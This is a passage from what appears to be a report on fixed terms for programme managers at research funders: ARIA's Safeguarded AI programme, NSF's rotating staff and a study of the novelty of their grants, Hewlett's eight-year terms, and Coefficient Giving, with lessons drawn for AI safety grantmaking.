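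Ammann still appears to lead the programme. In mid-October 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page listed her as programme director and Dalrymple as technical adviser. By late November, the team list did not include a director, but the page still carried the announcement of her appointment and named no successor.

### From power grids to cybersecurity

In early 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second phase of the applications area. The nine first-phase teams could finish their projects as scheduled, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress. The others lost the chance to compete for money they had reason to expect. ARIA had never promised them a second grant, but a team might well have hired staff or approached industrial partners expecting one.

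One of the teams, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of those supply chains, and identified promising uses for the programme's tools. The team continues to work with industrial partners, but a programme that puts cybersecurity first has less use for the team's knowledge of pharmaceutical supply chains.

ARIA's reason was that AI had advanced faster than the agency had projected. The original applications were meant to show a much safer way of giving people access to powerful AI than a general-purpose chatbot. The case for them relied on the possibility that developers would not make the most dangerous systems openly available, and ARIA concluded that this had not held. It also thought cybersecurity needed verified tools more urgently than other fields.

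Ammann published a new plan, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. She aims to let large numbers of AI agents produce software and other designs with machine-checked proofs. The programme will start with cybersecurity and may extend to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve. The toolkit remains the first technical area, and the applications area becomes the second.

The case for cybersecurity rests on how much work proofs take. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying seL4, a small operating-system core of 9,300 lines of code, took about 27 person-years. Few organisations can spare that much labour for their own software. But in a 2025 test on more than 12,000 specifications, standard AI models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, although only 27% in another. At the same time, AI was finding flaws in existing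 software faster than defenders could repair them. Proving that a whole class of flaws is absent would remove the need to find and repair them one by one.

Ammann invited teams to apply for £20 million. They would work in eight-week sprints, and an independent group of hackers would attack the results at the end of each. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects, whose targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. A team that started in November 2026 has time for about seven sprints before the programme ends.

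ARIA says the core mission "remains the same". This is true of the method, since the programme still builds tools for mathematical proof, but the purpose has changed more. Dalrymple wanted to show how society could deploy powerful AI safely, and to build agreement that it should be deployed only in this way. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient. A grantee who joined to influence how the world deploys AI might reasonably feel that the mission had changed.

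### What the change of director explains

The change of director cannot have caused the decision to drop the machine learning area, because that decision came first. Dalrymple attributed the decision to fast AI progress, and ARIA gave the same reason for cancelling the second phase of applications. In its *Annual Report + Accounts 2025–26*, ARIA again says it revised its AI programmes to keep pace with the technology.

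The cancellation of the second phase is harder to date. ARIA's announcement says the November decision happened "late last year", so the announcement dates from early 2026, but it could have come just before or just after the handover. Even an exact date wouldn't show who was responsible, since Dalrymple and Ammann both worked on the programme throughout.

The move to cybersecurity also began under Dalrymple, who had proposed his verified firewall in November. Ammann's call for proposals included similar components for protecting network boundaries. Her doubts about an international agreement had a precedent too. In January, while still programme director, Dalrymple said that the science needed to make advanced AI reliable would probably not arrive in time and that the next best thing was to limit the damage, as Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* reported.

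Ammann may have had more influence on how the new work runs. The eight-week sprints and regular attacks by hackers first appear in her call, and they suit a field that changes every few months. She may also have pursued cybersecurity more wholeheartedly than Dalrymple would have, or dropped the work on physical systems sooner. But she had advised him for well over a year, and some of the ideas that seem to be his in November may have been hers.

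The change of chief executive is another possible cause. Fisher's HACMS programme was very close to what Safeguarded AI now funds. ARIA had announced her appointment shortly before Dalrymple's November interview, in which he mentioned her as the incoming chief executive. There is no direct evidence that she steered the programme towards her own field, but a director looking for a new direction would have known that she was likely to understand this one.

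A single handover can't show what would have happened if Dalrymple had stayed. He might have published much the same plan in May, or defended the second phase of applications because he had recruited the teams himself. The public account also comes almost entirely from ARIA and the two directors, who have good reason to describe the change as smooth, and the nine application teams might describe it differently.

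ARIA could learn more from the other seven directors in the first cohort, whose three-year appointments ended in October 2026. If some stay and others leave, it could compare how often their programmes change course and how many grantees lose money they expected. This would be weak evidence, because the group is small and its subjects range from plants to brain monitoring, but it would be better than relying on one programme in a field where the technology changed so much in the same few months.

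### Whether an insider brings fresh expertise

Promoting someone from the same team seems to defeat one purpose of a fixed term, which is to bring in new expertise. Ammann had been at ARIA for well over a year, and Dalrymple had encouraged her to apply. They had developed the programme together, so the programme already had her expertise.

ARIA says she offers "fresh leadership" and brings her own network, experience and ideas, both to the programme and to the other directors. Her background does differ from Dalrymple's and includes political theory and the philosophy of science. She has also worked on hardware guarantees and on how parties who don't trust each other can verify safety claims. A specialist with good ideas can also do more with them once she controls the budget. But ARIA does not identify any decision that she made differently because of this background, and a funder without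 fixed terms could also promote a talented deputy.

The programme gained new technical knowledge in other ways. Agustín Martínez Suñé, whose research combines formal verification with machine learning, came from Oxford and now holds the specialist post. The eight new projects bring in people who work on production software, and the hackers who test it bring different expertise. A funder that promotes its specialist and then hires a researcher to fill the vacancy gains some new knowledge without immediately giving a newcomer control of all the grants.

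ARIA gets most of its new directors from the cohorts, and they usually start their own programmes, while an insider can take over a programme that is already running. This division seems sensible, because an existing programme has many grantees who need a director familiar with their work, and a new one has none. But it weakens ARIA's argument that continuity is overrated, since the agency went to considerable trouble to preserve continuity at Safeguarded AI.

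It also makes the limit on terms less strict than it sounds, because the limit applies only to the director's post and doesn't stop someone from working at ARIA before or after holding it. Dalrymple remains an adviser. If Ammann served a full five years as director from early 2026, she would leave in 2031, after nearly seven years at the agency. That would be longer than DARPA's hiring law normally allows, and long enough to see the results of grants she helped to choose in 2024.

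## The US National Science Foundation: rotating and permanent staff side by side

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has both temporary and permanent programme managers, so it comes closer to allowing a comparison between them than DARPA and ARIA, which have only temporary ones. Since 1970 NSF has borrowed researchers from universities, whom it calls rotators, and given them the same job as its permanent programme managers. Rotators usually stay for a year or two, and for four years at most.

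NSF supports research in every field except medicine. It receives about 40,000 proposals a year and funds roughly a quarter of them. *National Science Foundation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes two kinds of rotating staff. Most stay on their university's payroll while NSF reimburses most of their salary and benefits. They come for up to two years, and NSF can extend the stay by two more if the university agrees. The rest take unpaid leave and become temporary federal employees, usually for a year with the option of a second.

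About 80 rotators joined in a typical year before the recent cuts, and they made up about a third of the scientific staff. These figures come from Lampraki, Kolympiris and colleagues (2023), in *The new needs friends*, who compared the grants that rotators and permanent staff chose. The biggest difference they found in the two groups' working lives is that rotators still do research. They searched a publication database and found that only a handful of the permanent managers had published since joining NSF.

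### How a proposal reaches a decision

An NSF programme usually provides grants for one subject with no end date, unlike a DARPA programme. Several managers may share a programme, dividing proposals according to who knows the topic best. One rotator told Lampraki and colleagues that beyond this, permanent staff and rotators usually split the proposals "in an arbitrary way". Rotators can't handle proposals from their own university colleagues.

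The manager sends each proposal to outside reviewers, then assembles and leads a panel that sorts the proposals into those NSF should fund, should fund if money allows, and should reject. Managers typically follow the majority, but they don't have to. One rotator said of the final recommendation that "it was not a democratic vote". Another interviewee could fund a proposal that the panel had not recommended.

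A division director, who supervises several programmes, then approves or rejects the manager's choice. Until 2025, this was the last step for all but the biggest grants, according to *NSF faces radical shake-up as officials abolish its 37 divisions* (Mervis, 2025). Division directors rarely overruled a manager. NSF's managers have had more power than their counterparts at the National Institutes of Health, which funds medical research, because advisory councils there have the final say and rely on scores from outside experts.

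Managers also influence the result before anyone votes, by choosing the reviewers. A permanent manager once asked a rotator about a possible reviewer for a proposal that combined a very new technique with established research from another field. The rotator knew the man's work and thought highly of it, but had found him too conservative about the technique and suggested someone else. A manager who didn't know this might have sent the proposal to a hostile reviewer and taken the bad review at face value.

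### Who chooses more novel research

Lampraki and colleagues used a freedom of information request to get a list of rotators and matched it to the grants NSF awarded from 2000 to 2012. They also interviewed 37 people: 25 former rotators, seven current or former permanent staff and five people who had served on panels.

To measure novelty, they wrote a program that scores the similarity of two abstracts' wording from 0 to 1. A grant's novelty is the share of earlier abstracts against which it scores below 0.05. For example, a grant that scores below 0.05 against four out of ten earlier abstracts has a novelty of 40%. They calculated each grant's novelty twice, once against about 524 papers published in leading journals in the previous two years, and once against about 150 grants made by the same NSF programme over the same period.

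In the study's main result, rotators chose grants that were 10 percentage points more novel than permanent managers' grants on the first measure and 25 points more novel on the second. Permanent managers who worked beside a rotator also chose more novel grants, by 6.4 and 1.8 points respectively. The size of the effect varies a good deal when each comparison is repeated with other groups of permanent staff.

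| Comparison | Against recent papers | Against earlier grants |
|---|---|---|
| Rotators and permanent staff in programmes that never had a rotator | +10.0 points | +25.3 points |
| The same, but only in divisions that had rotators elsewhere | +20.0 | +26.9 |
| The same, but only grants from the same years | +7.0 | +28.3 |
| Permanent staff beside a rotator, and the same programme in years without one | +6.4 | +1.8 |
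| Permanent staff beside a rotator, and other programmes in the same division | +2.3 | +1.2 |
| Permanent staff beside a rotator, and programmes in other divisions | +0.1 (no clear effect) | +4.6 |

Rotators who were more active in research chose more novel grants. Those in the top tenth for recent publications chose grants 3.7 points more novel than other rotators did, with novelty measured against recent papers. For rotators with an unusually large number of co-authors, the difference was 5.9 points. Their permanent colleagues seem to have benefited too. Permanent managers who worked beside a rotator with a large network chose grants 13.7 points more novel than managers without a rotator did, compared with 1.9 points if the rotator's network was smaller.

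The interviews suggest how this happens. One rotator explained RNA sequencing to colleagues who knew only the older microarray method, because more and more proposals would use sequencing. Another had to tell a permanent colleague that a proposal the colleague thought terrific was scientifically awful. Criticism like this may be just as useful to a funder, though it would not show up as greater novelty and might even reduce it.

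The effect on permanent colleagues was also larger after a rotator's first year (10.7 points) than during it (6.4 points). If this is right, a one-year stay ends just as the rotator is becoming most useful to those colleagues.

### How far to trust the comparison

The main result compares 457 rotators with only 41 permanent managers, all of whom worked in programmes that never had a rotator. Those programmes were small, averaging 1.6 staff, compared with 4.6 in the rotators' programmes. A programme that one person runs alone may fund more conventional work for many reasons, such as an old and settled subject or the lack of a colleague to argue with.

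Lampraki and colleagues try to remove such differences by adjusting for the programme that made each grant, which in effect compares grants within a programme. But as they describe their two groups, no programme appears in both, because the permanent managers' grants all come from programmes that never had rotators. Comparing grants within a programme therefore can't reveal a difference between the groups, and the main text doesn't explain how the estimate overcomes this problem. On the second measure, the adjusted gap of 25 points is nearly twice the 14-point gap in the raw averages. The direction of the result is plausible, but I have little confidence in its estimated size.

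Comparing a programme with itself, in years with and without a rotator, avoids this problem and gives smaller effects. When a rotator was present, permanent managers' grants were 2.2 points more novel, measured against recent papers. The figure rises to 6.4 only after adjustments for factors including the number of staff in the programme, which goes up whenever a rotator arrives. Some comparisons with other programmes show no effect on permanent staff. A rotator probably influences her colleagues, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

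Rotators and permanent managers may also have received different kinds of proposals. NSF doesn't release rejected applications, so the study covers only funded ones. If NSF recruits a rotator because she knows a new technique, and managers divide proposals by expertise, she will receive the proposals that use that technique. Her grants will then look more novel even if a permanent manager would have funded the same ones.

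The researchers checked for other explanations of the effect. Rotators seem to arrive at irregular times for personal reasons, and one asked NSF to try him again when his son had finished high school. When the researchers repeated the analysis with false arrival dates, the effect disappeared. This makes it more likely that the effect depends on rotators being present, but that would also be true if colleagues handed them the most unusual proposals. Rotators and permanent staff had similar training, with about 44% of each group holding doctorates from members of the Association of American Universities, so rotators don't appear to be more talented.

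Novelty is also different from quality. An abstract can score highly for novelty because it uses unfamiliar words, or because it proposes an idea that researchers have avoided for good reason. Lampraki and colleagues cite other research in which novel grants often led to more influential work, but they don't track the outcomes of the grants in their own study. A new manager with a different speciality would raise the second measure just by funding different topics than her predecessor did.

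Even a perfect version of this study would not explain why rotators choose differently. They have an end date, but they are also active researchers with current contacts, and either could be the reason. The stronger results for rotators with many publications and co-authors suggest that research experience matters more than the end date. If so, a funder might get some of the benefit by hiring permanent managers straight from research and giving them time to continue it.

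### What rotators cost

From 2008 to 2017, the rotators who stayed on university payrolls made up about 12% of NSF's workforce and 17% of its staff costs, according to GAO. On average, they therefore cost about 50% more per person than the rest of the workforce, though that includes clerks and administrators as well as scientists. A federal salary cap applied to permanent staff but not to these rotators. NSF's inspector general calculated that using them instead of permanent employees cost an extra $6.7 million in 2012.

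That is less than a thousandth of NSF's 2022 budget of $8.8 billion. If rotators improve the choice of grants even slightly, they are worth the money. In 2017 NSF also began requiring universities to pay 10% of a new rotator's salary and benefits. Universities have a reason to accept this, since earlier research that Lampraki and colleagues cite found that departments benefit significantly when their rotators return.

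The less visible drawbacks may be larger. Rotators sometimes travel back to their universities to continue their research, and the inspector general has asked whether this leaves them enough time for NSF. NSF has acknowledged that constant turnover makes smooth transitions difficult. A professor who takes charge of a division also has to learn how a federal agency handles budgets and personnel, and may leave soon after learning it.

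The scheme creates conflicts of interest, because most rotators' employers also apply to NSF for money. In a 2017 report, the inspector general urged NSF to ensure that rotators could not see proposals in which they had an interest, according to InfluenceWatch. Some evidence on favouritism is reassuring. Lampraki and colleagues found that rotators' university colleagues won an average of 2.3 grants a year before the rotator went to NSF and 2.5 while the rotator was there. But this comparison would not detect a rotator favouring old friends at other universities.

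But NSF had not fully evaluated what rotators contribute. In 2018, GAO recommended that it do so and decide how many rotators it needed. NSF agreed, though its officials said rotators were so well blended into the permanent workforce that they were hard to evaluate separately. Lampraki and colleagues later gave a partial answer, which covered only novelty.

### Temporary heads and permanent deputies

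Rotators supervised staff as well as choosing grants. In October 2024 they held 27 of NSF's 279 supervisory posts, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's Use of Non-Federal Employees in Supervisory Positions* (2025). They filled six of the eight posts at the head of NSF's directorates, its largest scientific units, and 18 of the 36 division director posts.

Only one of the 28 deputy division directors was a rotator, and none of the seven deputy directorate heads were. NSF thus paired temporary leaders who knew their fields with permanent deputies who knew the agency. When a leader left, the deputy could explain past decisions to the next one. This preserves institutional memory better than DARPA's arrangement, in which a programme manager and her supervisor may both leave within a year.

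Letting rotators supervise federal employees also broke federal guidance. In July 2022 the government's personnel office said that people on loan may lead projects but may not rate, reward or discipline federal employees. NSF didn't begin looking for ways to comply until the summer of 2023. In September 2024 the personnel office confirmed that rotators could not hold supervisory posts, but within three months NSF had advertised two more supervisory jobs to them.

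A private foundation doesn't have to follow this guidance, but it may still face the problem behind it, which is that a temporary head who belongs to another organisation has to judge the careers of people who will stay long after she leaves.

### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 the Trump administration's plans to shrink the federal workforce changed the balance between rotators and permanent staff and put permanent jobs at risk. NSF fired about 10% of its workforce in February, including many programme managers, according to NPR's *National Science Foundation fires roughly 10% of its workforce* (2025). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the president of the staff union said NSF had illegally reclassified some permanent employees as probationary before the layoffs.

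Rotators faced deeper cuts. Harvey and Hiar (2025) reported in *‘Handcuffed’: NSF travel freeze threatens to drive out talent* that by April a travel freeze was threatening to drive some of them out. In May NSF abolished its 37 divisions. The next day it told staff in a memo, *Workforce Restructuring Actions* (2025), that it would cut its temporary workforce from 368 people to about 70 and did not intend to renew other temporary appointments. Rotators in senior executive posts would keep responsibility for their programmes but stop supervising federal employees.

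In its budget request for 2026, NSF planned to cut rotators on university payrolls far more than regular staff. NSF's *Organizational Excellence* shows these rotators falling from 300 to 70 full-time equivalents, a cut of 77%, and regular staff falling from 1,435 to 1,227, or 14%. An agency can shrink quickly by letting temporary appointments expire, while removing permanent employees takes longer and invites legal challenges.

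These were plans, and the outcome is less clear. Physics Today (2026) describes "a major reduction" in the use of rotators without giving a number. Government Executive (2025) reports a union estimate of total staff losses of nearly 600 people, or a third of the staff, by July 2025. But Eos' *After Restructuring, NSF Wants to Hire More Staff but Reduce Solicitations* (2026) gives a loss of 18.3% between September 2024 and October 2025. The two figures may cover different groups, since most rotators are not federal employees. In February 2026 NSF's chief management officer, Micah Cheatham, said that about 1,300 people remained on the payroll, "which is too low".

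The short appointments also gave NSF's leaders a way to change its priorities. The memo reserved the remaining temporary posts for key leaders and for fields the administration favoured, including artificial intelligence, biotechnology and quantum science. Cheatham later said the agency had not renewed people whose skills were "not a good match" for those priorities. A rotator who hopes for a two-year extension has reason to avoid displeasing whoever grants it. A single non-renewable term would remove that pressure, but she could still be sent home early.

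By 2026 permanent staff led the directorates. All seven new directorate heads had been permanent deputies, with between five and more than twenty years at NSF (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Elevates Career Staff to Lead Directorates*). The old pairing had given the agency experienced people who could take over at short notice, but it did not protect the agency from upheaval above the directorates. The White House dismissed NSF's governing board in April 2026, and by October the acting director and chief of staff were planning to leave by the end of the year (Zhang, 2026, *NSF Acting Director, Chief of Staff to Exit*).

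According to Granted AI, a software vendor, NSF programme managers have also needed only two reviews of a proposal, instead of three, since December 2025. One of the two can come from NSF staff, and panels have become optional. Individual managers therefore have more say over which proposals are chosen, at a time when fewer managers come directly from research. The written summary of a panel's discussion has also shrunk to between three and five sentences, so the next manager will have a less detailed record to consult.

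It would be very hard to tell from the cuts whether losing rotators makes NSF's grants less novel, because so much else changed at the same time. The agency also cancelled about 1,400 existing grants in three weeks in 2025, and in June 2026 Eos (2026) reported that NSF had made only an eighth as many new grants that year as in 2025.

### What an AI safety funder could borrow

AI safety funders rely less on panels than NSF did in the years that Lampraki and colleagues studied. This probably makes a programme manager's own technical knowledge more important, because no group of experts will correct her if she misunderstands a proposal. A manager who was recently a researcher might therefore help a foundation more than she would help NSF. But she could do more harm there, without a panel to restrain her if she is new to the job and favours her own approach too much.

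Some of what rotators do at NSF would matter less at a foundation. Much of their advantage seems to come from picking good reviewers, and foundations use fewer formal reviews, although a manager with many contacts will still know who to call about an applicant. Because NSF's managers mostly choose among the proposals they receive, the study also gives no evidence on whether rotators would be good at recruiting founders, as Coefficient's managers do. Helping a new organisation through its first years may take longer than a rotator's stay.

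Novelty may also be a poor guide for a foundation that renews many grants. A second grant to a laboratory that is doing well would score low on both of the study's measures because it resembles the first. A permanent manager who has watched the laboratory for years has an advantage in deciding whether to renew.

Conflicts of interest would be harder to manage in AI safety than at NSF. NSF draws rotators from universities across the country, so a rotator who recuses herself from her own university's proposals can still handle most of the others. AI safety has far fewer organisations, and researchers often move between them. A rotator on loan from a large grantee might have to stay out of the decisions where her knowledge is most useful. If she were on loan from an AI company, the funder would also have to decide whether she should judge grants to groups that criticise her employer.

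The loan also works best for people with secure jobs. A tenured professor can go back to her university after two years, but a small research charity may be unable to hold a post open, or may have closed by then. A foundation could pay the charity to keep the post open, as NSF reimburses universities. Reimbursement would cost more than it does under NSF's scheme if the rotator came from an AI company with much higher pay.

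If a team of twelve includes four rotators who each stay two years, the funder must replace two rotators a year, slightly fewer than the 2.4 people it would replace if all twelve had five-year terms. The eight permanent staff could train the newcomers. But a rotator who needs nine months to learn the job spends more than a third of her stay learning it. Many of NSF's rotators have an advantage in learning the job because they served as reviewers or panel members before they joined.

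When a rotator leaves after two years, almost all the two-year grants she made will still be running. A mixed team can prepare for this by also assigning each grant a permanent manager, who meets the grantee early and takes over when the rotator leaves. The rotator could concentrate on judging new technical work, and the permanent manager on renewals and on how well each organisation is run. A team of three could hardly divide its work this way.

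## The Hewlett Foundation: eight-year terms in a private foundation

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation limits its programme managers to eight years, about twice as long as DARPA usually keeps them. A co-founder of Hewlett-Packard and his wife set up the private California foundation in 1966. It has nearly $14 billion in assets and about 130 employees, and gives away more than $621 million a year, according to its 2026 job advertisement *Program Officer, Education*. It funds schools, climate policy, the performing arts, reproductive health and other causes, often supporting the same organisations for the long term. Its programme managers, called program officers, therefore take over portfolios that will continue after they leave. The program director who heads each team has the same eight-year limit.

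### Six years plus three, then eight

Histories of the rule usually begin with David Gardner, the foundation's president from 1993 to 1999. Under him, officers served six years and the board could approve three more. In 2005 Hewlett replaced this with a single eight-year term. The change gave officers two more guaranteed years, cut the maximum stay from nine years to eight, and ended board-approved extensions.

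The limit may be older than that. Walter Hewlett, the founders' son and then chairman of the board, told the Hewlett Foundation's newsletter in 2010 that it dated from the early years. In *Honoring 50 years of philanthropy*, the foundation's collection of former employees' memories, Faith Mitchell, who joined in 1987, recalls that her predecessor had left on reaching an eight-year limit. She may have projected the current rule onto the past. Other dates in the collection fit Gardner's version better, since four people who joined as officers or directors between 1991 and 2004 stayed about nine years (six plus three).

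The eight-year limit still applies in 2026. The education advertisement states it, and the Hewlett Foundation's *Program Officer* sets the same limit for a post managing about 70 performing arts grantees. The Hewlett Foundation (2025) also offered the director of the performing arts programme eight years. But the foundation will vary the term to suit the work. An officer in its Economy and Society Initiative, which funds new thinking about economic policy, gets five years because the foundation wanted the term to match the initiative's duration.

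Hewlett's presidents have stayed longer. Paul Brest served for 12 years and his successor, Larry Kramer, for 11. By the end of his tenure, each could have replaced every officer he inherited, as Tony Tether could at DARPA. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Departing Chief of One of America's Biggest Foundations Talks Inequality* (2023) reports Kramer's view that a leader needs ten years to get anything done but that staying more than 15 is unhealthy. If presidents need ten years, eight may be short for a programme director, who also has to build a strategy and a team.

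### What departing staff say for it

In *Q&A* (Cheney, 2019), Ruth Levine, a director whose eight years were ending, explained why the foundation had the rule. She said that grantmaking at Hewlett depends on relationships, since the foundation doesn't usually hold open calls for proposals. The board wanted regular openings for new ideas and relationships. The same reason applies to AI safety funders that recruit founders themselves, because a group the officer doesn't know may never get a chance to apply.

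Brest gave a related reason in Bridgespan's *The case for term limits for staff* (2013). He said he wouldn't have invented the limits but had come to think them "a very good thing", because they help keep relationships with grantees from clouding an officer's judgement. Walter Hewlett worried that officers would settle on one way of doing things, but in the same interview he said the foundation had failed more than once by staying with something too long. He didn't date those failures, but the limits had applied for many years by then, so at best they had only partly solved the problem.

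Daniel Stid, who directed Hewlett's grants on US democracy, wrote in Philanthropy Daily that the eight-year limit reminded him that "this is not my money". Because he had asked foundations for support in his previous job and expected to do so again, he tried to answer every inquiry promptly, even from groups he couldn't fund. In a second farewell essay, for the Hewlett Foundation, he added that the limit made him feel more urgency.

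An officer who expects to need money or a job from grantees could also be too kind to them. Some officers never return to the grantee's side. In *Confessions of a Program Officer*, written in the last week of her term, Schmidt (2016) said she was moving to another funder, Echidna Giving. The argument from sympathy depends on how many Hewlett alumni go back to asking for grants.

Helena Choi, an officer who made about 265 grants between 2009 and 2017, wrote for the Hewlett Foundation that the term gave her work an arc, from learning the job and deciding what she wanted to achieve to working on it and preparing to hand over. Without it, she would probably have planned a year at a time and might have looked for other jobs sooner. For someone like Choi, the limit partly encouraged staying for eight years, which is nearly the opposite of the urgency associated with the expiry dates on DARPA badges.

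Choi also valued being able to look for her next job openly, with her colleagues' advice. Although she doesn't mention it, this openness also lets the foundation assign a grantee's renewal to another officer if the usual one is talking to that grantee about a job.

Staff also say the limit brings in new kinds of people. Choi got her post because her predecessor's term had ended, and Levine said the range of backgrounds among staff had widened dramatically during her eight years. But Levine gave no figures, and the range also depends on whom the foundation hires to fill the vacancies the limit creates.

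All of this testimony comes from people who served out their terms and left amicably, and much of it appeared on their employer's own website. Stid admits to wearing "rose-tinted lenses", and an officer who resented having to leave would be unlikely to write a farewell essay. Nobody compares Hewlett's grants with those of a similar foundation without term limits. The essays are better evidence of how the limit feels to officers than of how it affects grantees, and a funder can learn grantees' views only by surveying them.

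### Handing over a portfolio

In a Hewlett Foundation post from about 2014, Levine explained the foundation's handover practices to worried grantees. Each officer works with a programme associate, who knows the grantees and sits in on more of the officer's conversations with them during the officer's final year. Officers also have "proposal buddies", fellow officers who review their proposals and suggest questions. If a post is empty for a while, the buddy can often take charge of its grants. The departing officer spends many hours updating the files, including her assessment of each grantee's performance and potential.

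The buddy is the most interesting of these. Unlike a DARPA support contractor, a buddy already does the same job as the departing officer. The scheme requires little more than some of a colleague's time, and would be just as useful to a funder with open-ended posts, where people leave with much less notice. If officers are frank in their written assessments, these preserve some of what DARPA loses when a manager leaves without recording an opinion of each team.

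Levine acknowledges the main drawback, a long series of "painful goodbyes" to good officers. Grantees also lose out in the months around a departure. Choi had processed most of her grants by July 2017 and left that September. Levine, who ran her programme, says a new officer has relatively few grants to decide on for about six months. Together, these gaps make a quiet period of roughly eight months, or 8% of an eight-year term. Most of the money still goes out, earlier or later, but a group with a new idea in October may have to wait until spring. There could be other losses in the last year that departing officers don't readily report, such as a reluctance to start anything difficult.

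Grantees also fear that a new officer will want a new strategy. In about 2014, grantees asked Kramer, by email and on two conference calls, how to prepare for a change of officer. In a summary for the Hewlett Foundation, he replied that strategies exist independently of the staff who devise them, and that staff changes don't lead to "radical shifts or the abandonment of a line of grant making". Levine tells grantees that tying each grant to a written strategy protects them from an officer's whims.

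This reassurance weakens the argument for fresh eyes. If the strategy binds a newcomer, her new ideas will have most effect when the foundation next reviews it, which it does every four to five years. Stid launched new strategies the year before he left. He expected his successor to carry them out and to lead a review after three or four years, nearly halfway through the successor's term. This is good for grantees who fit the strategy, but it also lets a director settle much of what his successor will do.

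Bob Barrett built up Hewlett's grants for conflict resolution from 1984, supporting university centres, mediators' organisations and professional associations. Steve Toben succeeded him in 1991, kept that structure and extended the work to peace efforts abroad. The programme closed in 2004. This account is Toben's own, but it fits the kind of handover Kramer describes, in which the successor adds to the work without first dismantling it.

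### A team of eight

Eight-year terms start when each person joins, so people who join in different years leave in different years. Strategy reviews follow a separate schedule. The Hewlett Foundation's *Program Officer, Climate Change Finance and Multilateral Initiatives*, for example, offers an eight-year term to work on a strategy that runs from 2024 to 2029 and to help develop later ones. An officer who started in 2025 would have four years of experience when that strategy ended and four years left to work on its replacement.

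Suppose a team has eight officers who joined a year apart and all serve full terms. One leaves and is replaced each year. Just after a newcomer arrives, the officers have served between 0 and 7 years, an average of 3.5. A year later, just before the next departure, the average is 4.5. It therefore stays close to four years.

If all eight had joined on the same day, their average experience over the eight years would also be four years, but it would then fall from eight years to zero when they were all replaced. Staggering their start dates prevents that drop but doesn't raise the team's average experience over time. A foundation that hires a whole team to launch a new programme will face the same drop eight years later, unless some people leave early or it gives them terms of different lengths, as ARIA can with its cohorts.

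The officer who leaves each year is one of eight but takes 8 of the team's 36 years of combined experience, or 22%. Some officers also leave early to move house, study or take another job. If about 10% a year did so, the team would replace roughly three people every two years, and average experience would fall to about 3.5 years. The Hewlett Foundation's gender equity and governance team has a similar number of officers, with nine among its 20 staff.

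Even with eight-year terms, officers would often leave before their longest grants ended. Levine's programme set aside money for five-year grants to international charities. If these grants started evenly through an officer's term, 63% would still be running when the officer left.

### Why few foundations do the same

Hewlett is "pretty unique" among foundations in limiting how long programme staff can stay, according to Choi (2017), in *The Hewlett Foundation Program Officer Term Limits*. The limit addresses a common problem. For *Foundation Strategies for Attracting and Managing Talent*, Shmavonian (2003) interviewed presidents and personnel heads at 13 American foundations, most of them large. The foundations had little trouble attracting or keeping officers, because the work is interesting and the pay is good. They found it harder to get people to leave at the right time and to keep those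 who stayed from going stale.

Shmavonian found that foundations tend to avoid confrontation and seldom plan an officer's move to another career. She wondered whether some changed a programme's direction as a disguised way to remove unproductive staff. Fixed terms would spare grantees that upheaval, because those staff would leave anyway and the foundation could keep its strategy, but they would also force productive officers to leave.

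The Ford Foundation has used limited terms in at least one programme. Its *Program Officer, Building Institutions and Networks* offered a renewable three-year contract in 2025 and called the post "term-limited". But the programme was due to end in December 2027, so the contract is weak evidence of how Ford employs its other officers. By contrast, the Packard Foundation, which William Hewlett's business partner endowed, let at least one manager stay and advance. Walt Reid joined in 2006 to direct its conservation and science programme and rose to vice president. Hewlett's rule would have limited him to eight years as a director.

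### Slow fields and fast ones

An eight-year term suits work that is slow to show results. When Schmidt left in 2016, she recalled that ten years earlier most research on education in poorer countries had asked how to get children into school. Only one organisation, in India, was sending citizens out to check whether children were learning. By 2016 there were similar programmes in nine countries, and four more were starting. An officer on a three-year term would have seen little of this and could easily have concluded that the early grants had failed.

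It also takes time to get to know the people in such a field. In *Talent in Philanthropy*, a speech he gave as president of Atlantic Philanthropies, LaMarche says a newcomer may need years to learn the rivalries among human rights groups or the history of a failed reform. But he points out that newspapers expect a good reporter to master a new subject in months, and warns that a specialist can become captive to her own opinions.

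In AI safety, knowledge of people and organisations probably lasts about as well as it does elsewhere, but technical knowledge goes out of date faster. Within a few years, new AI models overtook both Dalrymple's plan at ARIA and Elliott's language work at DARPA. An officer who relied on what she knew on her first day would probably be out of date before her third year, so shortening the term from eight years to five wouldn't solve the problem. She needs ways to keep learning during the term, such as time for her own research or rotators as colleagues. Reviewing the strategy only every four or five years would also be too slow.

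Stid defends rotation partly by arguing that philanthropic strategy isn't "brain surgery or rocket science", so people from many backgrounds can do it well. That may be true of grants for democracy or the arts, but it is less true of technical AI safety, where a programme manager may have to judge whether an experiment on a model's inner workings is sound. Fewer people could take over the job, and a forced departure does more harm.

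An eight-year limit would remove few people from a fast-growing team, but they would be the ones who remembered the field's early failures. If a funder's team doubles every two years and nobody leaves, only one manager in sixteen will have served eight years or more. Someone who began making AI grants at Coefficient in 2015 would have had to leave in 2023, just before the largest increases in its spending.

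Hewlett may soon have to decide whether to set a fixed term for an AI programme manager. In August 2026 it was seeking a head for a new programme of grants on AI, cybersecurity and other emerging technologies, under a strategy its board approved in July. According to the Hewlett Foundation's listing, *Head of Emerging Technology and Security Initiative*, candidates need at least ten years' experience, and the head will be expected to change the strategy as the field changes. The listing gives no length of term.

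## Coefficient Giving: open-ended posts in AI safety grantmaking

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, hires programme managers for open-ended posts. Its November 2025 job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety*, describes "a full-time, permanent position". Yet most of the people who used to run its technical AI safety grants did so for about two years, less than a typical stay at DARPA. Luke Muehlhauser, by contrast, has run its AI governance and policy grants since about 2019.

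### What long service is supposed to bring

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser argues that experience matters because Coefficient's staff have followed a decade of grants and see private information about grantees and what they achieve. A newcomer can read the files on a past grant, but she will find it harder to tell whether a laboratory's director is being more optimistic than usual, because she has no earlier conversations with the director to compare.

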